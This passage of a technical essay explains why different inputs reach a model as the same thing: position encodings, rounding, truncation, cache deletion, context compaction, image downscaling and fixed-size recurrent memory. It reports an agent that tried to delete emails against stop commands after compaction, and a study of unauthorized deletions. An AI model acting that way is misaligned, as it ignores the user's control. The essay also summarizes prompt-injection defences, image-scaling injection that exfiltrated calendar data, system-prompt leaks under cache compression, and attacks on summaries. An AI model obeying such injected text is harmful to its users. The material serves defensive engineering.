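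*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's task. Standard security tools can then analyse where the program would send data. The paper also explains that a language model should not be the checker, because if the model blocks 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can look for the other 1%.

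Writing the policy is the hard part. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project to say that the work is finished. The policy should let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else. The user's next request may need different permissions, and by then the conversation already contains untrusted text.

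The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar recommendation in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately. David C warns that prompt injection may never have such a complete remedy, because a language model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

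This is compatible with Karpathy's comparison. Nameless tokenization protects control tokens in the way that sending queries and data separately protected SQL, but it doesn't stop a model from following instructions in ordinary text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. One suggested rule is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, an assistant reading a shop's web page shouldn't be able to cancel a customer's order, because the page has no permission to cancel it.

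## Position, repetition and rounding in transformers

The previous section's methods for telling a customer's message from a web page all relied on order, because a marker applies to the tokens that come after it. Attention is not sensitive to order unless the designer adds something to make it so.

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. To update one token's vector, an attention step scores every token in the text against that token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The step multiplies every token's vector by a matrix, averages the results using those weights, and adds the average to the vector being updated. Most layers compute several such averages, called heads, in parallel. A small neural network then processes each vector separately.

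With one token per word, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three tokens in different orders. If an attention score depends only on the two tokens' vectors, "dog" has the same three scores in both sentences. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "dog" also gets the same new vector in both. This is also true of the other two words and of every later layer. The network is therefore equivariant to reordering, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the output vectors without changing them.

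Many text classifiers and search systems then average all the vectors into one, a step called pooling, which discards the order. Both sentences therefore give the same result whatever the weights are. Using the last token's vector instead of the average doesn't help when the last tokens match, for instance when both sentences end with a full stop.

Such a network can't count either. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, give the example of "10" and "1100". With n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, the weighted average has the form

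(n₀·a·v₀ + n₁·b·v₁) / (n₀·a + n₁·b),

where v₀ and v₁ are the vectors for the two digits and a and b come from the scores. Doubling both n₀ and n₁ leaves the result unchanged, so only the proportions of the tokens survive.

### What masks and position schemes restore

Language models that write text use a causal mask, which limits each token's average to itself and the tokens before it. The average for "bites" includes "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man" in "man bites dog". The mask therefore lets order affect the vectors even without position numbers, though the effect can take two layers to reach the last token. In the first layer, the average for "man" covers the same three vectors in "dog bites man" and "bites dog man". But that layer gives "dog" and "bites" different vectors in the two orders, so the second layer can give "man" different results.

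Position schemes supply the missing information more directly:

| Design | Where position enters | What can still come out the same |
|---|---|---|
| No mask and no positions | Nowhere | After pooling, any reordering, and any two texts with the same proportions of tokens |
| Causal mask alone | The choice of tokens to average | Runs of one repeated token |
| Learned absolute positions | The token's own vector | Nothing within the length limit, for almost all weights |
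| Distance penalty (ALiBi) or rotary positions | The attention scores | Runs of one repeated token |
| Grouped distances (T5) | The attention scores | Runs of one repeated token and, in a single layer, swaps of distant tokens |

GPT-2 encodes absolute positions by learning one vector for each position in the text and adding it to the embedding of the token there. Relative schemes use only the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score in proportion to that distance.

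Rotary positions, which Llama, Qwen and Gemma use, also depend only on distance. Before computing a score, the model rotates a vector q from the token it is updating and a vector k from the other token, each by an angle proportional to its place in the text. If Rᵢ is the rotation for place i, then

(Rᵢq)·(Rⱼk) = q·(Rⱼ₋ᵢk),

so the score depends on the places i and j only through their difference. Different pairs of numbers in the vector rotate at different speeds. The fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token. A full turn is 2π radians, and no whole number of tokens adds up to a whole number of turns, so no two distances give exactly the same set of angles.

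Rounding can make two positions indistinguishable. Many language models run in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits and can't represent the number 257. A program that stores token positions in this format rounds 257 to 256, which gives two neighbouring tokens the same angle. The usual precaution is to compute the angles with 32-bit numbers.

T5 adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between tokens, and by design all distances of 128 tokens or more share the same number. If "dog" and "man" are both more than 128 tokens before the end of a text, swapping them doesn't change the last token's attention average in the first layer. A deeper network can still separate the two texts, because tokens closer to the swapped words have different vectors after the first layer, and the last token can attend to them in later layers. An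 engineer who finds this kind of grouping should therefore check the whole network before reporting a collision.

### A run of one repeated token

Suppose a security tool uses a model to check whether a string of As fits in a 256-character block of memory. The answer is yes for 256 As and no for 264. If the vocabulary has a token for eight As, the two strings are 32 and 33 copies of that token.

If position affects only the attention weights, and the input contains nothing but the run, the two strings collide exactly:

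1. Every copy starts with the same vector.
2. The attention step averages identical vectors. The weights may depend on position, but they add up to 1, so the average is that same vector.
3. The small neural network processes each vector separately, so it gives every copy the same result.
4. The next layer therefore starts with identical vectors again.

If the input is a single token repeated, the last token's state is the same whether there are 1, 32 or 33 copies. This holds for any weights, with or without a causal mask, and with rotary positions, ALiBi or T5's relative position buckets.

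A different token at the start breaks the tie. Many tokenizers add a special start token, though Qwen's don't by default, and in practice the tool's question would also come before the string. Consider one head with a start token followed by n copies of another token, and suppose that distance doesn't affect the scores. If the start token counts r times as much as one copy, its weight in the last token's average is r/(r + n). Adding one more copy changes this weight by

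r/(r + n) − r/(r + n + 1) = r / ((r + n)(r + n + 1)).

For r = 1, the change is roughly 1/n². Training can produce a larger r, but the change stays below 1/(4n) for any r. In a run of 1,000 tokens, one more copy changes the weight by less than 0.00025.

Such small changes can disappear in rounding. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Suppose that r = 1 and that one number in the last token's state equals 1 plus the start token's weight, or 1 + 1/(n + 1). After rounding, it takes these values:

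| Length of the run | Stored value |
|---|---|
| 51 to 84 tokens | 1.015625 |
| 85 to 254 tokens | 1.0078125 |
| 255 tokens or more | 1 |

A model that had to count from this number alone would have to give the same answer for every run of 255 to 1,000 tokens. Its best answer would be the midpoint, 627.5, which is wrong by up to 372.5. A real model's state contains thousands of numbers, and later layers can magnify small differences, so real models should be able to tell longer runs apart than this.

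The weight on any text before the run shrinks in the same way. Suppose k tokens precede the run and every score lies between −B and B, as happens with rotary positions because rotation doesn't lengthen a vector and the model normalizes its vectors first. The k tokens' combined weight in the last token's average is then at most k·e²ᴮ/n. This falls to zero as the run grows, so the final state approaches that of the run alone. The run may have to be very long, though. For B = 10, e²ᴮ is about 485 million, so the bound is uninformative for inputs of realistic length, and a trained model's output may still depend on an earlier question throughout such an input.

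### The injectivity theorem and the positions it covers

With learned absolute positions, 32 and 33 copies are easy to separate, because the last copy carries the vector for place 32 in one case and place 33 in the other. This is the design for which Nikolaou and colleagues proved in October 2025 that different token sequences almost surely have different last-token states. By the zero-set argument described earlier, they needed only one separating weight setting for each pair of sequences. They construct it as follows:

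- If the last tokens differ, set the layers' weights to zero, so that every vector passes through unchanged, and give the two tokens different embeddings.
- If the lengths differ, do the same but give the two final places different position vectors.
- If the sequences have the same length and last token, find the first place where they differ. Use position vectors to make one head put almost all its weight on that place and copy the token there.

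The second and third constructions rely on the table of position vectors, so the proof doesn't cover models with rotary positions. The theorem is false for rotary models without a start token, since no weights can separate 32 copies from 33. These models are an example of the exceptional case that von Strauss allows for, in which some pair of prompts collides under all weights.

The theorem probably still holds for rotary models with a start token and at least two layers, though Nikolaou and colleagues don't prove this. If one head's scores are all zero, its weights are equal, and it can copy a 1 from the start token and a 0 from every other token. The head then gives the token in place i the value 1/i, which identifies its place much as a learned position vector would. A second layer can use that value as in the proof.

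They also had to show that training doesn't lead the weights into a collision. A step of gradient descent moves each weight setting to a new one. It could push a whole region of settings into the thin set where prompts collide only if it flattened that region, which requires a certain determinant to be zero throughout it. When all weights are zero, the determinant is

(1 − η²|w|²)ᵈ,

where η is the step size, d is the length of the token vectors, and w is the difference between the target probabilities and equal probabilities for all tokens. The length of w is below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size below 1. The determinant is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume.

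Von Strauss extends the argument to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Both are common in large training runs, so the theorem applies to an idealized version of how companies train models.

Developers can also create a collision by adding several new control tokens to a trained model and giving each one the average of the existing embeddings. When two tokens have exactly the same embedding, the model computes the same states for prompts that differ only in which of the two they use. It cannot tell the new tokens apart as inputs until further training makes their embeddings differ.

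### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection. They compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the final layer, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

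In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added each token in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and compared the results. They again report no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs per prompt, but not GPT-2 Small, the other model tested, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives only about 13 billion pairs for all ten prompts.

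Llama, Mistral and Gemma use rotary positions, so the searches on those models are separate evidence rather than a check of the proven theorem. The searches also mainly provide evidence about ordinary text. Some of the closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were Python snippets that differed only in the number of trailing line breaks. This fits the analysis of repeated tokens, although even these states were more than 1 apart.

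The team also stored the weights of several models at 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance in the final layer was 1.274 at 32 bits, 6.597 at 8 bits and 2.281 at 4 bits. They conclude that quantization preserves the separation. But rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose states can still have many digits, and a larger distance may only mean that the vectors are longer. Von Strauss, who did find collisions at 4 bits, rounded the states themselves.

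Von Strauss also gives a simple test that can rule out two states merging when they are rounded. If a state has d numbers and the rounding step is δ, each number moves by at most δ/2, so the whole state moves by at most √d·δ/2. Two states therefore can't merge if they are more than √d·δ apart. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so √d is 64, and states 0.620 apart remain distinct for any step below about 0.0097. A larger step might merge them.

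Von Strauss divided the distance between two prompts' states by the number of places where their texts differed, and found that this ratio tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. The fall is weak evidence that a single changed token is hard to detect in a long prompt, because two unrelated texts differ in almost every place and the divisor therefore grows with length. The smallest distances relative to the size of the vectors stayed roughly constant.

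### Representational collapse

Barbero and colleagues studied the inputs that such searches are likely to miss. They compare a sequence with a copy in which the last token appears once more. Their theorem shows that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, a result they call representational collapse. It has three conditions:

- the token vectors have limited size;
- position affects only the attention scores;
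- the effect of position fades to zero with distance.

The theorem allows any text before the repeated token, so it covers more than runs of one token. It is less certain that the theorem applies to rotary models. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that the effect of rotary positions doesn't always fade with distance. They leave a precise treatment of rotary positions to future work and offer a simulation instead. In a single untrained layer with vectors of 64 numbers, the states converged at similar lengths with all four position schemes tested. For runs of one token, the bound above doesn't require the effect of position to fade with distance.

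They then measured the effect in Gemma 7B, a trained model with rotary positions. They asked it to count the ones in a sequence and compared its final states with and without an extra 1 at the end. When every digit was a 1, the difference was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. With randomly chosen digits, the states also moved closer together as the sequence grew, but more slowly. In a similar test, the model had to copy a long string of ones, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

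Barbero and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model at the time, failed at simple counting and copying, but these failures are weaker evidence of collapse. The model had to add up a string of ones, count the ones in a sequence, or count how often the word "car" appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, even when it worked step by step from examples, and its most common answer by far was 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that it was estimating instead of counting, which a model could do even if its internal states were all different.

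In the copying test, the sequence was a string of ones followed by a single 0, and the model had to give the last digit. At about 300 digits, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one". It did much better when the 0 came first and the question was about the first digit. A hint that the digit might not be a 1 also helped considerably.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to this test, because the sequence ends in a 0 and the question follows it. The improvement after the hint suggests that the model still had the necessary information but failed to use it, which would make this a learned failure. Google has released several newer models, so the lengths at which Gemini 1.5 failed are weak evidence about current ones.

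Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of early tokens by counting the routes from each token to the final state. In a network with two layers and five tokens, the first token has five routes and the last has one. They use these routes to derive an upper limit on how much a change to each token can affect the final state. This is a plausible explanation of the copying result but not a proof, because the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, and a higher limit for early tokens doesn't guarantee that their actual influence is greater.

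### How both theorems can be true

The two theorems cover different position schemes. Nikolaou and colleagues study models that add a position vector to each token, so the last token starts out with different vectors for 32 and 33 copies. Barbero and colleagues study models that use position only in the attention scores, so the last token starts out with the same vector in both cases.

The two conclusions would be compatible even if both applied to the same model. In exact arithmetic, a start token can give every run its own final state, but the gaps between those states shrink towards zero, like the gaps between 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A computer with limited precision therefore eventually stores neighbouring states as the same number.

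Runs of a repeated token that differ in length by one may become indistinguishable at 50 tokens or at 50,000, depending on the model, its precision and the text before the run. An engineer can measure this by running the model on the real system prompt followed by n and n + 1 copies of a token, comparing the stored states, and repeating the comparison with 32-bit arithmetic. In the example with the value 1 + 1/(n + 1), neighbouring runs first round to the same value at 13 and 14 tokens in bfloat16, and at about 2,900 tokens in 32-bit arithmetic.

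### More prompts than states

Limited precision also makes collisions unavoidable among prompts of ordinary length. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each freely chosen token takes about 16.97 bits, and 3,863 tokens take about 65,550 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 3,863 tokens than states, and at least two of these prompts must share a state. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts more than thirty times as long.

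The argument holds for any weights, but the weights determine which prompts collide. These collisions are therefore learned, and retraining can change which pairs collide but cannot eliminate collisions.

The searches were unlikely to find such pairs. Even if each final state were a random string of only 40 bits instead of 65,536, the expected number of matches among 5 billion pairs would be about 0.005. Finding no collisions therefore shows that accidental ones are rare in ordinary text. It is little evidence that the model is safe from an attacker who can compute its states and deliberately search for two prompts that produce nearly the same state.

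When two prompts give a chat model the same final state, only the probabilities for the first token of its answer have to match. To produce the second token, the model also uses the vectors it stored for the earlier tokens, and these may differ between the two prompts. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers per layer, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each, far more than the 17 bits needed to identify the token. The counting argument therefore doesn't imply that the stored vectors collide.

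Nikolaou and colleagues developed SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a text from one layer's vectors at every position. It finds the tokens one at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the next vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The researchers conclude that a company that stores these vectors is in effect storing its users' text.

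Some systems use only one final vector per input, such as a safety filter that calculates a score from it or a search system that stores one for each document. If two inputs produce the same vector, these systems must treat them identically, because there is no second token at which the inputs could differ. Engineers should therefore check these systems for collisions first.

### Different states, same answer

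A model can also give the same answer to two prompts whose states are far apart. Nikolaou and colleagues added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to each of 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia. The most likely next token was always "dog", which was correct because the passages didn't affect the right answer. However, the closest two final states in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.227 apart.

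The same thing can happen when the difference matters. A model may have clearly different states for 256 and 264 As and still answer "yes" to both because it never learned to use the difference. The injectivity theorem rules out only missing information as the cause. To find the cause, an engineer can train a simple classifier to predict the string's length from the final state. If the classifier succeeds on lengths it wasn't trained on, more examples may teach the model to answer correctly. If it fails, the cause may be rounding, or the information may be in a form that a simple classifier can't use.

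### Repairs for long repetitions

The most reliable fix for the memory question is to have a program count the characters. The software should give the program the original string, because a model that can't tell 32 copies from 33 may also miscopy the string when it calls the program. Barbero and colleagues raise the same concern about relying on tools.

If the model has to count by itself, the software can break up the run with separators, such as the commas in the test with Gemma, before the text reaches the model. Numbering the groups would help further, since the last number would nearly give the answer. The software must add the separators the same way every time and remove them from any text it passes on. Higher precision also helps, but it uses more memory and only moves the problem to longer runs.

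Another option is to limit each token's average to a fixed number of recent tokens, called a sliding window. Barbero and colleagues recommend this because it stops the weights from spreading over an ever longer text, and they cite Gemma 2 as an example. If every layer has a window, however, this creates an exact collision. With L layers and a window of W tokens, the final state depends only on the last L(W − 1) + 1 tokens. When position affects only the scores, all runs of the same token longer than that have the same final state, regardless of what precedes them or how precise the arithmetic is. Gemma 2 avoids this by alternating windowed layers with layers that cover the whole text.

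## Inputs too large for the model

A sliding window limits how much text each layer of a model handles at once. Many systems also shrink large inputs before the model receives them, because it accepts only a limited number of pixels or of tokens (its context window). Any such step must turn some different inputs into the same one, since there are more large inputs than small ones.

### Text that the software cuts off

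Truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens and drops the rest, so the model cannot tell apart inputs that differ only in the dropped part. Suppose an assistant at a pumping station keeps the last 8,000 tokens of its input. An engineer supplies a 9,000-token manual and then asks, in 20 tokens, "The pump is running and the pressure is rising. Should I open valve 7?" The software drops the first 1,020 tokens of the manual.

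At one station, the dropped part contains the rule "Never open valve 7 while the pump is running." At another, it contains "If the pressure rises while the pump is running, open valve 7 at once." If the manuals are otherwise the same, the model receives the same 8,000 tokens from both stations. The correct answer is no at the first station and yes at the second, so the model must answer wrongly at least half the time at one of them.

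The reply "Please check the start of the manual" might be acceptable at both stations, but nothing in the 8,000 tokens shows that a part is missing. A complete, shorter manual with no rule about valve 7 would give the model the same input. If the software inserts a marker such as "1,020 tokens removed here", the model still can't tell the two stations apart, but it can tell a cut manual from a complete one, and training can teach it to ask for the rest.

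If the end of the input were dropped instead, the model would receive the rule without the question. Components of one system may also truncate the same input differently. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) describes a system that finds objects in a picture from a written instruction. One component accepts up to 512 text tokens and drops any excess from the start, while the vision-language model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, including those for the image. If an instruction has 600 tokens, the first component does not receive the opening 88.

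### Sliding windows and deleted cache entries

A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache grows with the text, so some systems delete entries to save memory. Deleting entries doesn't always make two inputs indistinguishable, because the model computed the remaining entries while the deleted ones were still available, and they may carry some of the same information.

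The sliding-window limit from the previous section still applies. L layers with a window of W tokens can carry information at most L(W − 1) positions, which is 16,352 for 32 layers and a window of 512.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested how far information travels in practice. They put a secret code before some filler text, kept 512 tokens in the cache and asked the models for the code, with four possible answers. When they instead gave the models only the last 512 tokens as fresh text, and the code was not among them, accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing.

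With the original cache, accuracy just after the code's own entry became unavailable was 32% for the smallest Qwen model, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79% to 56% when the code moved only eight tokens further back. That model has 32 layers, so information could in principle have travelled 16,352 tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach at roughly one window, regardless of the number of layers, because repeated averaging dilutes the information.

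Short tests can miss this loss. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) limited Llama-3.1-8B to 64 tokens at a time, including the first four tokens of the text, which models need for stable attention. The model kept 99% of its average score on six standard benchmarks. With a window of 128 tokens, it found a fact hidden in a text of about 500 tokens every time, but in a text of about 4,000 tokens it found the fact only 9.2% of the time.

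Other systems choose which entries to delete by estimating how important each one is. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five such methods on system prompts that contained a task and an order not to reveal the prompt. When the order came before the task, the models still did the task well under heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal the prompt. The methods had deleted more of the order's entries than of the task's. Chen and colleagues reduced the leaks by protecting chosen words from deletion and by spreading deletions evenly across the instructions.

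### Summaries of long sessions

When an agent's session nears the limit of its context window, the software often has a model summarize the history and then continues from the summary alone, a process called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison quotes, Yue reports that the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

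Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of these had unauthorized deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent disobeyed an instruction it had received, which a collision can't explain.

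If two sessions differ only in one instruction and their summaries are identical, the sessions collide from then on. The collision is usually learned, because the summarizing model received the instruction and a better one might have kept it. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries and other shortening methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. Truncating the session to its five latest turns kept almost none. A separate program that copied the user's constraints into a list and attached it to the summary kept more than 90%.

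Newer models still lose rules when they summarize their earlier work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models wrote many summaries and also dropped more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

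In real coding sessions, the same team found that summaries lost 6.2% of the user's requests for features but 36.8% of instructions about what not to touch. An agent can work out a requested feature from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Benchmark scores mostly measure whether the agent finishes the task, so they can stay the same when a summary omits a prohibition. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes attacks that exploit compaction by biasing the summary towards leaving out a legitimate constraint.

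### Images that match after shrinking

Image software shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from a group of old ones. The simplest methods either average the group or keep one pixel from it. The table applies both to blocks of four pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

| Block (top row / bottom row) | Average, rounded | Top-left pixel only |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 200 / 200, 0 | 100 | 0 |
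| 100, 100 / 100, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 255, 255 / 255, 0 | 191 | 255 |
| 255, 255 / 255, 255 | 255 | 255 |

If software shrinks an image by averaging each block of pixels, a checkered block can become identical to a plain gray one. If it keeps only the top-left pixel of each block, a white block with a black dot elsewhere becomes identical to a plain white one. When that dot is the decimal point in "1.5 mg", the shrunken image is identical to one that shows "15 mg". Two images shrink to the same image when each block in one gives the same result as the matching block in the other. This depends on the shrinking method, so an engineer has to know which one the software uses.

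Commercial services shrink ordinary documents. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models receive a 1920×1080 screenshot as 1456×819 pixels at standard resolution, which is 57% of the original pixel count. A scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels is within the limit of 1,568 pixels per side, but it still shrinks to 924×1307 because a separate limit applies to the total number of image tokens. OpenAI also resizes images, but rejects any that still exceed 30,000 patches (small squares) afterward. An error message is safer than silent shrinking because it is an appropriate response to every image in the collision class.

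Moderate shrinking often does little harm. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three models on 780 optimization problems that included images. Average accuracy was 16.1% at full size, 15.6% when each side was 60% as long, and 2.4% at 20%. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that every model could read text 6 pixels high or smaller on its smallest images, but needed larger text when the service shrank the image more. A test on small images can therefore miss a failure on large scans with print of the same size. Cropping the important area and sending it separately often avoids the shrinking.

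A model can also misread a detail that remains after the image is shrunk. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) lists shrinking as one of three main causes of poor performance on detailed images. The other two arise later, in the vision encoder and in the language model's attention.

A user may see the full image while the model receives the reduced one. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated images that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions after shrinking. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full image, so the user could not see the instructions. In one demonstration on another Google product, the model followed such instructions and sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or else showing users what the model receives.

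### Models with a fixed-size memory

A recurrent model reads one token at a time and uses it to update a state, which is a fixed-size set of numbers. State-space models such as Mamba and models with linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, also work this way when they generate text. What these models produce after reading a text depends only on the state, so if two texts lead to the same state, the model must continue both in the same way at every later step. A transformer can still use its stored vectors for the earlier tokens.

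A state of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a sequence of 15,421 tokens takes 262,157 bits. By the counting argument of the previous section, some sequences of this length must share a state, whatever the model's weights.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this argument into a bound on copying. A model with |S| possible states can produce at most |S| different copies. If there are D possible tokens and all sequences of length L are equally likely, then

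P(correct copy) ≤ |S| / Dᴸ.

In the example, this is 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ / 2²⁶²¹⁵⁷, or 1 in 8,192. The bound assumes that each value in the state has limited precision. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that with unlimited precision, such bounds do not constrain the number of values in a state, because a single number could hold a whole text in its digits.

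The problem arises later with natural text because it is predictable. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a small transformer that needed about 3.4 bits per token for most held-out text. At that rate, 262,144 bits could hold roughly 76,000 tokens instead of 15,420. But a phone number or an unexpected "not" is hard to predict and takes more bits. A model that has lost such a detail may replace it with something more common, and the result will still read well.

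Jelassi and colleagues tested the effect of predictability by shuffling the words of ordinary texts before asking models to copy them. Both transformers and Mamba models copied the shuffled texts less accurately, but Mamba's accuracy fell more, and the largest Mamba model copied no shuffled text of 300 tokens correctly. In another test, the models had to look up a number in a phone book. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

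The order of the input also mattered. Small recurrent models trained to find a given sequence in a longer text did poorly on long texts when the sequence came after the text. When it came before the text, they succeeded even on texts much longer than those in training, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. Putting the question before the document may therefore help a model with a fixed-size memory.

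### Why recall fails before the memory is full

The bound assumes that the model uses every bit perfectly. Linear attention is less efficient because it adds all its memories together. For each token it multiplies a key vector kᵢ by a value vector vᵢ to make a table of numbers, then adds this table to the state. If all keys have length 1, reading the state with key kⱼ gives

vⱼ + Σ (kⱼ·kᵢ)vᵢ, summed over all i other than j.

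The sum is interference from the other memories. It is guaranteed to be zero only if every other key is at right angles to kⱼ, and at most d keys of length d can all be at right angles to one another.

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small linear-attention models to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The models correctly copied about one token for every 30 values in the state. For a state of 16,384 values, that is about 546 tokens, while the counting bound for such tokens is 21,845, 40 times as many. Accuracy in a related recall test fell gradually as the models had more to remember, as expected from interference.

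Models trained in the ordinary way fall short of even this practical limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto also gave language models a passage followed by an exact copy and measured how many of the copy's tokens each model predicted correctly when given the correct tokens up to that point. For passages of 2,048 tokens, a transformer scored 95.4% and DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, scored 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, which it could also reach without seeing the passage, by guessing each token from the earlier ones in the copy. After training on copying, the same design scored 99.8% at that length. Most of the original failure therefore came from training, not the architecture, though training on copying also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

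A milder change repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to words that depend on distant context. It raised the linear models' average accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points, but made them slightly worse at general language modelling.

### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Full attention stores vectors for every token, so the counting bound for a fixed state does not apply to models that use it. The bound does apply if every attention layer has a sliding window, because the window and the recurrent state together have a fixed size.

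Some tasks need both recurrent and attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves this for a task in which a model has to follow a series of swaps and then look up the item at the resulting position. A hybrid model can solve this task, but a purely recurrent model can't, and neither can a pure transformer if a standard assumption of complexity theory holds.

The recurrent layers may still be a poor backup for exact details. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested hybrids by having them read a text and then answer a question with either the attention cache or the recurrent state erased. It concludes that the recurrent state doesn't work as a memory the model can look things up in. An engineer who deletes cache entries from a hybrid shouldn't assume that the recurrent layers have kept the same facts.

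Training affects how much the recurrent layers learn to store. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) found that larger attention windows made hybrids worse at long-range recall. With a short window, the model has to use its recurrent memory during training. Varying the window size at random during training gave better results on both short and long texts.

### Checks at the lengths used in deployment

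The software should log whatever it drops, along with the reason and the limit that applied. The stage that shortens the input has to write this log. As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes, errors in a summary can't be detected from the compacted context alone. For an agent, a program can keep the user's prohibitions in a separate list and check after each compaction that all of them are still in the context. If the software also saves the full history to a file, the agent can recover a lost instruction, but only if it opens the file.

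For images, an engineer can make two copies of a typical document that differ in one important detail, such as a decimal point, then shrink both with the production code and compare the pixels. If all the pixels match, the model cannot tell the copies apart. If a few differ slightly, the engineer has to test the model on both. Anthropic publishes code that calculates the reduced size and advises developers to resize images before uploading them, so that their copy matches the one the model receives.

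Recall tests should use texts as long as those in deployment, with the important sentence at the start of some, in the middle of others and at the end of the rest. Each test needs two versions that require different answers, such as the two valve rules, and the model should pass only if it gets both right. Otherwise a model that always answers "no" would pass half the tests.

Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in some documents and checked whether a linear-attention model gave the new ones. It gave the new answer to 14.4% of ordinary questions, but to 60.3% when the prompt repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document. A wrong answer to one wording therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

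## Graphs that message passing cannot separate

A graph neural network can lose details of an input with only six nodes because of how it gathers information, whereas a recurrent model loses them when a text is too long for its memory.

A graph consists of nodes and of edges, each of which joins two nodes. Graphs can represent friendships between people, bonds between atoms, or the variables and constraints of a planning problem. Most graph neural networks process them by message passing. Each node starts with a vector that describes it, such as a person's age and job, and the network then repeats three steps, once per layer:

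1. Each node collects the vectors of its neighbours, meaning the nodes with which it shares an edge.
2. The network combines these vectors with a function that ignores their order, such as a sum, because neighbours have no natural order.
3. A small neural network computes the node's new vector from its old vector and this combination.

To answer a question about the whole graph, the network adds up the final vectors of all nodes and computes the answer from the total. Renumbering the nodes therefore never changes the answer.

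### Color refinement as an upper limit

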